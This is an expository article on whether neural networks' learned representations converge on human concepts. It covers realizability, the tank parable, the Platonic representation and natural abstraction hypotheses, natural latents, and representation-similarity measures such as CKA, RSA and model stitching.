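# Evidence that learned representations converge on human concepts

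## What it means for a learner to be able to reach the intended concept

In machine learning, concept learning means finding a general rule from labelled examples. A person sorts some inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into those that fall under a concept and those that do not, and a program, the learner, returns a rule for sorting the rest. This rule is a function from inputs to labels, also called a classifier or a model. The *intended concept* is the distinction the person has in mind while labelling, including how it applies to cases nobody has seen yet. Many different rules fit any finite set of labels, so a learner can reproduce every label it received and still return a rule other than the intended concept.

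A learner cannot reach the intended concept if that concept is not among the rules it considers. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of a shopper who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango at the Groningen market is good. Every mango is a point in a square, and every possible rule marks some part of the square as good. Suppose the learner considers only rules that divide the square with a straight line, and the good mangoes are the ones of middling softness. The good mangoes then form a band across the square with bad mangoes on both sides. No single straight line can separate the band from both sides, so the learner cannot find the correct rule however many mangoes it tastes.

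The set of all rules a learner could in principle end up with is its *hypothesis set*, and *realizability* is the assumption that the correct rule belongs to that set. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of such problems, splits a learner's error accordingly. Estimation error is the amount by which the returned rule does worse than the best rule in the hypothesis set, and more data reduces it. Approximation error is the error of that best rule:

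approximation error = the minimum of L(h) over all rules h in the hypothesis set,

where L(h) is the probability that h mislabels a randomly drawn input. Data does nothing for this second quantity. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that theorems cover only the estimation side; whether the approximation error is low depends on what one knows about the domain, and the analysis there stays informal. So anyone who needs to know whether a concept is within a learner's reach has to go and look for evidence. Even a low L(h) can mislead, because it counts only inputs that the source of examples actually produces. A rule can have an error of zero and still depart from the intended concept on everything else.

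### The tank parable

The standard illustration is a parable about tanks, which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) retell in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The US Army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It works so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one, and that the network has learned to sort the pictures by brightness.

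The tank story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which contradict one another on whether the network relied on the weather, the time of day or the development of the film. The story likely grew from a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. It is still useful as a thought experiment because it clearly shows that the labels leave open which concept the network learns.

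One remedy is a learner that keeps several hypotheses and requests a label when they disagree. Taylor and colleagues describe a strict form of this, "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the labels. It classifies an input only if all of them agree, and otherwise it returns a "don't know" symbol and a human supplies the answer. Suppose the learner holds two hypotheses, one about the type of tank and one about brightness. The two conflict on a bright photograph of an American tank, so the learner requests a label, which eliminates the brightness hypothesis. Under suitable conditions, such a learner makes no critical errors and needs only a limited number of labels.

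Taylor and colleagues call one of those conditions a strong realizability assumption, meaning that one of the hypotheses has to be correct. If "the sky is blue" replaces the hypothesis about tank type, both hypotheses label the bright photograph of an American tank "Soviet", and the learner gives that wrong answer without requesting a label. From the outside, it looks just like a learner that has settled on the right concept. Labelling that photograph anyway would eliminate both hypotheses and expose the problem, but the procedure gives nobody a reason to do so. Taylor and colleagues would like a learner that flags inputs none of its hypotheses can model well. They know of one variant of KWIK that handles some such cases, but even for linear rules it may need a number of labels exponential in the number of dimensions.

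Requesting labels can also make the problem worse. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical learner that has settled on brightness as its concept and tests the boundary with random pixel fields of intermediate brightness. The user, who doesn't understand what is happening, labels them all "not tanks". These labels give the learner a more exact threshold for the wrong property.

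### From what a network can express to what training reaches

A neural network computes its output in *layers*. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by adjustable weights and passes the results through a fixed nonlinear function. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. By the universal approximation theorems, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired if the layer is wide enough. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show whether training will find them. Yang (2025) makes this distinction in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks*, writing that one hidden layer is enough "to represent (not learn)" the function.

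A large network, then, meets realizability in the nominal sense almost trivially, since some setting of its weights computes tank type and another computes brightness. The open question is which rules training will reach. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines the effective capacity of a learning algorithm (the network together with its training procedure) as the set of hypotheses it reaches on at least one dataset. Ideally, this set would be small and well behaved.

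The effective set is not small. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on data whose true labels had been replaced with random ones. Because the labels no longer had any relation to the images, they expected training to stall or slow down badly. Instead, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, though they failed on new images. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that even the effective set is not simple in the sense that classical theory requires.

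"Reachable on some dataset" is too weak a standard here, though. With enough labels of the right kind, a network may reach almost anything, but a person with a concept in mind can give only a limited number of labels, all from that concept. The *effective hypothesis set* here means the rules that a given network and training method will reach in practice with a realistic amount of data. Arpit and colleagues give a reason to include the data in this definition. They found that networks treat real data quite differently from noise, learning simple shared patterns first and memorising later, and they doubt that any measure of effective capacity that ignores the data can explain why networks generalise.

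*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the nominal and effective sets can differ. The inputs in its experiment were the 128 strings of seven bits, which allow 2^128 possible yes-or-no rules, and the network could provably express all of them. Mingard and colleagues trained it on 64 of the inputs and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit the training labels perfectly, and a learner that picks among these at random does no better than chance on the test. The trained network did far better when the target rule was simple, meaning that its list of 128 answers compressed well, and poorly when the target was very complex. When they drew the starting weights from a wider distribution, which weakens the network's bias toward simple rules, training reached different rules and performance on the simple targets dropped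 sharply, even though the network could still express every rule.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes this combination as a soft inductive bias: a very flexible hypothesis set, plus a preference among the rules that fit equally well. On this picture a concept is rarely just in or out. It has a price. Wilson uses a bound in which each rule h gets a weight P(h) before any data comes in. With probability at least 1 − δ, and n training examples,

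error on new inputs ≤ training error + √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ).

The smaller the weight of a rule, the more examples it takes to get the same guarantee for it.

The bound holds for any choice of weights, so it does not show whether the intended concept has a large weight. A general preference for simplicity does not show this either, and may favor an unintended concept. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a simple solution to a hard problem appears to work, even on held-out test data, it is most likely a shortcut that will fail under somewhat different conditions. Measured in pixels, brightness is a far simpler property than tank type. But Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the simplicity of a single rule depends on the encoding, so a rule that is short in one language is long in another. For a network, the relevant language is whatever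 its layers already compute.

### What a representation makes cheap

The list of numbers that a layer assigns to an input is that layer's *representation* of the input. A *readout* is a simple rule, usually linear, that computes a label from a representation. Wilson writes the whole network in these terms as

f(x) = w · φ(x, v),

where φ(x, v) is the last hidden layer's representation of input x, v stands for all the weights that produce it, and w is the readout. Older methods also compute a weighted sum of features, but someone fixes most of the features in advance. A neural network learns them from data, and so it learns which inputs count as alike. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may differ in nearly every pixel, yet a network trained to predict the angle can place them close together in its deeper layers.

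A linear readout can be unable to express even a simple concept. Suppose an office wants to flag forms that carry exactly one of two required signatures. Let A be 1 if the first signature is present and 0 if not, and let B be the same for the second. A linear readout flags a form when w₁A + w₂B + c > 0. To leave an unsigned form unflagged, it needs c ≤ 0. To flag both kinds of half-signed form, it needs w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + c > −c ≥ 0. But w₁ + w₂ + c is the score of a form with both signatures, so any weights that meet the earlier conditions also flag that form, which they should not.

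Now add one more feature, the product AB, which is 1 only if both signatures are present. The readout A + B − 2AB, with a threshold of one half, gets every case right:

| A | B | AB | A + B − 2AB | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Programmers call this rule exclusive or (XOR). *The XOR Problem*, a textbook chapter, describes it as the simplest yes-or-no function that a single-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, cannot compute.

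The same algebra gives a small version of the tank problem. If the office has labelled an unsigned form and both kinds of half-signed form, but no fully signed one, then every linear rule on A and B that fits these three labels flags the fully signed form, as the derivation above proved. A KWIK learner with those rules as its hypothesis set would therefore flag the form without requesting a label. If the learner also had the feature AB, its hypothesis set would include both "at least one signature" and "exactly one signature". These rules disagree about the fully signed form, so one label for that form is enough to choose between them.

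A network with a hidden layer can learn to compute the product AB, so XOR is nominally in its hypothesis set from the start. But what the network already represents determines how easily it can learn a concept. If the representation already contains AB, training only has to find a weight for it. If not, the network must first learn the feature from the labels, and there may be too few of them. A designer cannot supply every product in advance, because a thousand features have 499,500 pairwise products, even before counting combinations of three.

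### Five claims that are easy to run together

"The network has the concept" can mean at least five things.

| The concept is... | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| expressible | Some setting of the network's weights computes it. |
| decodable | Some readout recovers it from a representation the network already computes. |
| learnable from few labels | Training on as many labels as a person will realistically give arrives at it. |
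| used by the network | The network's own outputs depend on it. |
| the same as the human one on unusual inputs | The network's version and the person agree on cases unlike the training data. |

A decodable concept is also expressible, since the layers up to that representation, together with the readout, form a network that computes it. Decodability implies almost nothing else on the list. With a representation of a thousand numbers and a hundred labelled photographs, any labelling of those photographs has a linear readout that fits it, barring coincidences in the data. A readout for tank type can therefore exist even though training on the labels finds one for brightness. How many labels are needed to rule out the alternatives is a separate question.

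A network can also encode a concept without using it. A tank classifier could encode both tank type and brightness in its last hidden layer but give tank type zero weight in its final readout. A linear probe, which trains a new readout on the frozen network, could then recover tank type accurately even though the network's own output ignores it. A network may also use a feature that tracks tank type in ordinary photographs but fails on a Soviet tank under a tarpaulin, which a person who had watched the crew cover it would still recognize immediately.

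Which claims matter depends on the plan. The fourth is essential for someone who intends to rely on the network's present behaviour, but not for someone who intends to train a new readout on top of the network, because then it doesn't matter how the network used the concept before. The fifth is the hardest to test, and it matters for both plans because the intended concept by definition covers cases outside the training data. Each kind of evidence, from similarity scores to brain recordings, has to be judged by which of these claims it can support.

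### The inference under test

One hopeful argument would remove much of the worry about whether a network can learn the concept a human intends. The argument is that separately trained networks converge on similar representations, and that humans have these representations too. Some layer would then already represent the intended concept, or nearly so, and a modest number of labels would pick it out. Wilson gives some support for the general idea, writing that neural networks learn representations that are "relatively universal across real-world problems", but compares them with other kinds of model, not with people.

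Agreement among networks is weak support if they share a source of error. A hundred networks trained on the photographs in the parable could all converge on brightness. The second step has to rule this out by comparing networks with people directly, but an overall resemblance may provide little evidence about any one concept. For example, if each signature form is described by the pair (A, B), the squared distance between any two different forms is 1 or 2. Adding a third coordinate equal to AB/10 changes no squared distance by more than 0.01, so the two representations are practically identical by any measure based on distances. Yet a linear readout can recover "exactly one signature" only from the second representation, by giving the new coordinate a weight of −20.

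The last step, from the concepts people share to the one a labeller intends, also needs an argument. The labeller may have in mind a distinction that most people never draw, such as a legal category or a rule particular to one office. Even if a network's representations match the shared concepts, that distinction could still be hard for it to learn.

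## Why different learners might arrive at the same concepts

The argument for convergence starts from separately trained networks that arrive at similar representations. If a network that has seen only photographs and a network that has read only text both learn the concept of a tank, the cause must be something they share. That could be the world that produced their data, the way networks learn, or the people who took the photographs and wrote the text. Theories of convergence differ mainly in which of these they rely on.

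### Three pressures towards a shared representation

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conjecture that networks with different objectives and different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the events behind them correspond to the objects. They propose that many tasks, large capacity and a bias towards simplicity would drive the convergence.

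Each task a network must perform rules out representations that cannot support it, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. For example, a network that only has to detect whether one of the signature forms has any signature can treat three of the four possible forms alike. If it must also flag forms with exactly one signature, it has to separate those from fully signed ones. If it must also report whether the first signatory has signed, it has to keep all four apart. But tasks constrain which information a layer keeps more than how the layer arranges it. The pair (A, B) keeps all four forms apart but lacks the product AB, which a linear readout needs for "exactly one signature".

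According to the capacity argument, a larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to be able to express the best representation for its objective. Two small networks may settle on different approximations, while two large ones both come close to the optimum. The argument holds only if there is a single optimum and different training objectives share it, and Huh and colleagues present both conditions as suppositions.

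A larger network also has more ways to fit the same data, which by itself would lead to more variety. Deep networks favour simple fits, as Mingard and colleagues found with their seven-bit strings, and this preference is supposed to counteract the variety. Huh and colleagues conjecture that it grows stronger with network size.

None of this is proof. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) still lists the simplicity and multitask arguments as hypotheses that theorists are trying to support. Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts. The tank classifier in the parable is such a system, since nothing in its single task penalizes relying on brightness. A network that also had to describe the terrain, the crew and the weather would need to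 represent far more, though it would still represent brightness.

### An idealised world in which convergence is exact

Huh and colleagues work out one case mathematically to suggest what the networks might be converging on. In this case, the world is a sequence of discrete events, and an observation turns each event into a picture, a sound or a sentence. They assume that this mapping is deterministic and one-to-one, so each event yields exactly one picture, for example, and no two events yield the same picture.

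The learner in this world is *contrastive*, meaning that it learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It assigns a vector f(x) to each observation and uses the inner product of two vectors as its evidence that the pair belongs together. At the optimum,

⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩ = log [ P(x₁ | x₂) / P(x₁) ] + c,

where P(x₁) is the overall frequency of x₁ in nearby pairs, P(x₁ | x₂) is its frequency when the other member of the pair is x₂, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two observations. If thunder makes up 10% of observations overall but 40% of those close to lightning, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is 2 bits. If lightning made no difference to the frequency of thunder, the PMI would be zero. A function that gives a similarity for every pair of inputs is called a kernel, so the learner recovers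 the PMI kernel up to a constant.

One-to-one observations preserve probabilities. Two pictures occur close together exactly as often as the two events behind them, and so do the two matching sentences. A learner f that sees only pictures x and a learner g that sees only sentences y therefore arrive at the same kernel for the underlying events z:

⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩ − c = PMI(z₁, z₂) = ⟨g(y₁), g(y₂)⟩ − c′.

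Two sets of vectors with the same inner products differ at most by rotation and reflection, and a readout's threshold can absorb the constants. So in this world, any concept that a linear readout can recover from one learner can also be recovered linearly from the other. But a particular concept may not be linearly decodable from either, because the kernel records how often pairs of events occur together, and a rule specific to one office may not correspond to any simple direction in the resulting vectors.

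The derivation also assumes that the world is smooth enough for some set of vectors to reproduce the kernel, and that there is enough data and training to find them. The one-to-one assumption is the most demanding, because a caption like "a tank in a field" fits thousands of photographs. Huh and colleagues raise this problem, asking whether language can describe the experience of a total solar eclipse and how a picture could convey a belief in the freedom of speech. For such cases they suggest a weaker version, in which two representations agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and the capacity of each network. As preliminary support, they report that more detailed captions bring language models' representations closer to those of vision models.

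Later proofs have not removed the difficulty. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) examines a theorem about networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of a scene from another view. The theorem shows that their representations agree up to a single rotation, provided no two states of the world produce the same view. Captions break that condition, so the theorem does not cover the caption experiments that accompany it. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) establishes perfect convergence in an idealised model, but most of that model's global minima (the weight settings with the lowest possible training error) lack the shared representation. Convergence in the model therefore depends on which minimum training reaches. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence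 for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, starts from physics. A gear consists of a vast number of jostling atoms, but its angle of rotation is all one needs to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divides his general claim into three parts:

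1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself.
2. Human-compatibility: these low-dimensional summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Evidence for one part of the natural abstraction hypothesis need not support the others. A newsletter summary posted in the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a follow-up study of randomly connected variables with linear relationships and Gaussian noise. The information linking two distant regions, each containing 110 variables, had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, which supports abstractability. This result provides little evidence about human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the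 parts of a random network. Wentworth hoped to support convergence by proving theorems.

### Natural latents

Suppose Alice and Bob have probabilistic models that make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob uses a large neural network. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's.

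The answer rests on two conditions. A latent Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent Λ′ is *redundant* if each part alone is enough to compute it:

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Either of two separate regions is enough to estimate the temperature, and once it is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region provide no further information about the other.

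The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. When Λ is fixed at some value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both always equal Λ′, and two independent quantities can be equal with certainty only if neither varies. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′, which means Λ′ is a function of Λ.

The translatability result follows. Assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it. Naturalness is also necessary if this is to hold for every mediator Bob might choose. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because given X₁ there is nothing left in X₁ that could vary with X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. By the same reasoning it must be a function of X₂, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.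 If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other.

The results still hold approximately when the mediation and redundancy conditions are slightly violated. Wentworth and Lorell measure the violations in bits of entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about a variable. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits, the mediator leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable.

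In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is zero. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch, which is effectively whether most flips were heads or tails. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, unless the coin is close to fair. They calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

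A rough check gives the same figure. 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the winner is in doubt only when the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. This happens with probability 6% and leaves about one bit of uncertainty, which averages to about 0.06 bits. By the theorem, the bias determines the winner to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The winner is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. Someone who already knows that heads won would still expect about 900 heads in the second batch after seeing 900 in the first.

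### How far the theorem reaches

Alice and Bob must assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. They can disagree about everything else, and a reply under *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that they may have learned from different sources. But they must agree on unusual cases too. If a network predicts everyday photographs as a person would but gets photographs of tanks under tarpaulins wrong, the exact guarantee no longer holds. The approximate guarantee may allow large errors on those photographs because they are rare.

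The learners must also divide the world into the same parts, because the division can determine whether a concept is redundant. Take the concept "exactly one signature" on a form. If X₁ and X₂ are two photocopies of the whole form, the concept is redundant, because either copy reveals it. If X₁ is the first signature, X₂ is the second and the two are statistically independent, the concept is not redundant, because neither signature alone reveals it, and the theorem offers no guarantee for it.

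Many concepts may have no natural latent of their own. An exact one exists only if the two parts have some computable quantity in common and are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell note that the interesting cases are usually approximate. If an expert can identify a tank's type from either the left or the right half of a photograph, tank type is redundant, but it does not mediate between the halves, because they also share lighting and camera angle. A representation that does mediate must determine whatever can be read from either half alone, which includes tank type and may include overall brightness. When it includes both, the theorem implies that the representation contains both concepts from the parable, but it provides no basis for choosing between them. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will probably require several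 latents with different conditions attached, and treats the single natural latent as a building block.

The theorem concerns what information a representation contains, and doesn't show that a simple readout can recover the concept. This is its main limitation for someone who has to teach a concept with labels. The converse half of the proof depends on letting Bob use raw data as his latent. Tank type is a function of the pixels in any clear photograph, but a learner that starts from pixels may still need a huge number of labels. In the example of the two photocopies, the pair (A, B) is a natural latent and "exactly one signature" is a function of it, but no linear readout can compute that function.

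Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect learners to represent natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to make its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant variable, which makes it useful to a system that has to cope with losing any one input. This part of their argument would matter most for learning from few labels.

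### Convergence as a contingent fact

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, draws an analogy with sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins. The author is probably Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher who opened an earlier post with the same comparison. These animals had very different ancestors but evolved nearly the same shape because they all had to move fast and efficiently through water. The shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same water but have no spine, look very different from sharks.

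On this account, learners form the same abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments, and they may stop agreeing if their architecture or training changes. The most general pressure is to compress information. An atom-by-atom description of an apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but describing it as a single object takes only a few numbers, so nearly any learner with limited memory has reason to represent objects. According to the post, arithmetic and approximate objects should be very widely shared, liquids and containers should be common among learners that live at a human scale, and money and promises should appear in learners that study people or their data. The post's main example of how agreement depends on architecture and training is the image classifier. Its labels match people's on natural photographs but differ on slightly altered ones, and it does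 better if it has to classify consistently across several resolutions.

The post accepts natural latents as one important source of convergence. It objects to treating convergence in general as evidence that a concept reflects the structure of the world, because similar learners might agree because of traits they share. This matters most for concepts that must stay reliable under strong optimisation. A language model's concept of goodness, for example, could match the human one in nearly every ordinary case and still diverge from it under such optimisation.

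Some commenters doubted that the two accounts differ. One argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are nearly universal, so even agents with different senses should share many abstractions, though the commenter guessed that human "good" is not among them. Another, commenting on a later copy of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, called the convergent evolution of wings and the physics of flight two sides of one phenomenon. This is partly right, but birds and bats obey the same aerodynamics with wings that are built very differently. The analogy therefore gives little reason to expect a learner to share a labeller's concept if that concept is more like "feather" than "lift".

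Another dispute concerned similarity. Colours that cluster tightly in one coordinate system can be scattered in another, so if concepts are clusters, they seem to depend on an arbitrary choice of dimensions. A defender of natural abstractions replied that if points drawn from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions are distorted smoothly and reversibly, the clusters disappear, but the data still contain enough information to recover the two groups. The defender conceded that the human visual system could not recover them from the distorted picture. A linear readout could easily fail too, so the reply supports the existence of the shared concept but does not show that it is any easier to learn.

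### The objection from shared data

People took most of the photographs and wrote most of the text that today's large networks learn from. A vision model and a language model might both represent cars because people photograph cars as separate things and have a word for them. Their agreement would then be weak evidence about how the world itself divides up. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* described how training a network to predict English captions encourages it to learn the distinctions that English makes. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit the available hardware, which could also produce convergence.

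This is partly good news for someone with a human concept in mind, because human-made data should make human concepts easier to learn whether or not they are natural in Wentworth's sense. The objection mainly weakens predictions about networks that learn from other sources, such as simulations or their own trial and error, and about distinctions that people rarely write down or photograph.

Another commenter on the same post argued that a learner can recover a human concept from the world only if the concept depends mostly on the thing it describes, and not on the history or biology of the people who use it. This condition more plausibly holds for trees than for justice. A third commenter gave the example of airspace law. American law traditionally let landowners control the space above their land without limit, but the rule changed after the invention of the aeroplane. A learner could not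 have worked out the new boundary from knowledge of soil and air alone.

Wentworth replied that needs and experience do affect which abstractions people use, and that a tribe on an equatorial island might have no concept of snow. But he conjectured that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another. A rough indication would then be enough to pick one out, which would explain how people learn a word without an enormous number of examples. If he is right, a few labels might be enough to identify such a concept in a network that already uses it. It may be safer to rely on a weaker idea from the comments, that even if the same data has many useful abstractions and no unique best set, a network that learns enough of them may learn the human one too.

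### Observations that would separate the accounts

All of these accounts predict that networks trained on web data become more alike as they grow, so observing this would not help decide between them. An experimenter would have to vary the data and the learners separately to do that.

Training networks on detailed physical simulations, or on sensor recordings that nobody selected or captioned, could test the objection from shared data. If the networks still learned recognisable human concepts, shared human data could not explain them. Wentworth's original plan comes close to this test. He proposed to simulate a realistic system, compute which information matters at a distance, check whether people recognise that information, and look for it inside networks trained on the simulation.

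Distinguishing natural abstractions from merely convergent ones requires the opposite design, which keeps the data fixed and makes the learners as different as possible. The networks could differ in architecture or training objective, or one could use sonar and another a camera in the same rooms. A natural concept should survive any change that leaves the network with limited resources and good predictions about the relevant parts of the world, whereas a merely convergent one should disappear or shift its boundary under some of those changes. The difference should be most visible on inputs that someone has optimised to exploit it.

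The results could still be hard to interpret, because a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can blame any failure on a weak network or a concept that was never natural. Wentworth said in the comments that he was unsure exactly which intelligent systems his claim covers, and a reviewer of the post asked what would count as success or failure. A fair test would have to settle that in advance, for example by stating which changes of data and architecture the concepts of temperature, tree and landownership should each survive.

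## Measuring how alike two networks' representations are

Two networks can represent the same information differently. One may represent each photograph as a vector of 512 numbers and the other as a vector of 768, and even networks with identical designs won't necessarily use the same coordinate for the same feature. Subtracting one network's vector from the other's is therefore meaningless. Researchers instead test whether both networks place the same inputs close together, or whether one network can use the other's vectors.

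### From inputs to a score

To compute a similarity score, an experimenter runs both networks on the same set of inputs, picks a layer in each and compares the two lists of vectors those layers produce. The choice of inputs, layers and comparison method can each change the result. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the picture to the vision model and the caption to the language model, then matched each picture's vector with its caption's. A language model produces a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), so the researchers averaged these over the caption. Using only the last token's vector gave no strong signal of similarity.

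Some researchers did not know at what depth two models would agree, so they scored every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The maximum of many scores tends to be high even for unrelated networks, which is one reason such scores need correcting. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* avoids this problem by always using a language model's middle layer.

### Three similarity scores

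The *mutual k-nearest-neighbour score* counts shared neighbours. Let S₁(i) be the k items closest to item i in the first representation, leaving out i itself, and let S₂(i) be the same for the second. For n items,

score = (1/n) · Σᵢ |S₁(i) ∩ S₂(i)| / k.

Suppose two networks each assign a single number to six pictures, and k is 2:

| Picture | Network 1 | Network 2 | Two nearest in network 1 | Two nearest in network 2 | Shared |
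|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 2 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | 2 | 1 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| horse | 4 | 6 | dog, cat | car, bus | 0 |
| car | 8 | 7 | bus, plane | horse, bus | 1 |
| bus | 10 | 8 | plane, car | car, horse | 1 |
| plane | 11 | 12 | bus, car | bus, car | 2 |

The networks share 8 of 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.67. Two unrelated networks would average 0.4, because each picture has only five possible neighbours. If k were 5, any two networks would score 1.

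The score ignores the order of the k neighbours, their distances and the arrangement of everything further away. If the plane were at 100 instead of 12 in network 2, no list of neighbours would change. Huh and colleagues chose this score partly for that reason, since it may not matter exactly how dissimilar an orange and Bill Gates are in each network.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses all the items at once. Let X be a table with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate of the first representation, shifted so that every column averages zero, and let Y be the same for the second. Then

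CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. With one coordinate per network, as in the example, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, which is 80² / (90 × 82), or 0.87. Moving the plane to 100 in network 2 lowers it to 0.40.

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling a representation doesn't change its CKA score, but other invertible linear maps can. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map could not tell representations apart when their vectors have more coordinates than there are inputs, because such a map can generally turn any set of vectors into any other.

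CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the vectors vary most. Suppose two networks' representations share one direction with variance 10, and each also has ten directions with variance 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other. Half of the variance in each network is then unrelated to the other network, yet CKA is 100/110, or 0.91. If one network encodes a concept in a low-variance direction, the other could lack that concept with hardly any effect on the score.

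*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, correlates the two networks' lists of pairwise distances:

RSA = correlation of d₁(i, j) with d₂(i, j) over all pairs i < j.

The six pictures form 15 pairs, and the correlation is 0.74. Like CKA, RSA is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling. Adding a constant to every distance also doesn't change the RSA result. A version that correlates ranks is unaffected by any stretching that preserves the order of the distances. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to a variant of RSA under certain conditions.

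The three measures give scores of 0.67, 0.87 and 0.74 for the same six pictures. A score of 0.8 can therefore mean different things on different measures, and none of the three shows which concepts the networks share.

### Stitching one network to another

Suppose someone adds a thousand random coordinates to a representation. CKA falls, although all the original information is still there and a later layer could simply ignore the additions. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, use this example to argue for a functional test. *Stitching* takes the early layers of network B and the late layers of network A, freezes both, and trains a simple layer s, usually linear, to connect them. The cost of the replacement is the

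stitching penalty = minimum over s of L(A_late ∘ s ∘ B_early) − L(A),

where L is the error on A's task and ∘ means that the output of one part feeds the next. A penalty of three percentage points means that A loses three points of accuracy when B's layers replace its own, which is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8.

The method goes back to *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2015). Lenc and Vedaldi started with AlexNet, an image classifier with a 43% error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced its early layers with those of other networks and trained a connecting layer on ImageNet. Without a trained connection, the error rate exceeded 99%. With a trained connection, the first layer of a network trained on photographs of places worked as well as AlexNet's own. When the first five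 layers were replaced, the error rate was 65% with layers from the places network and 50% with layers from another ImageNet network. The early layers were largely interchangeable, while the later ones depended more on what each network had learned to classify.

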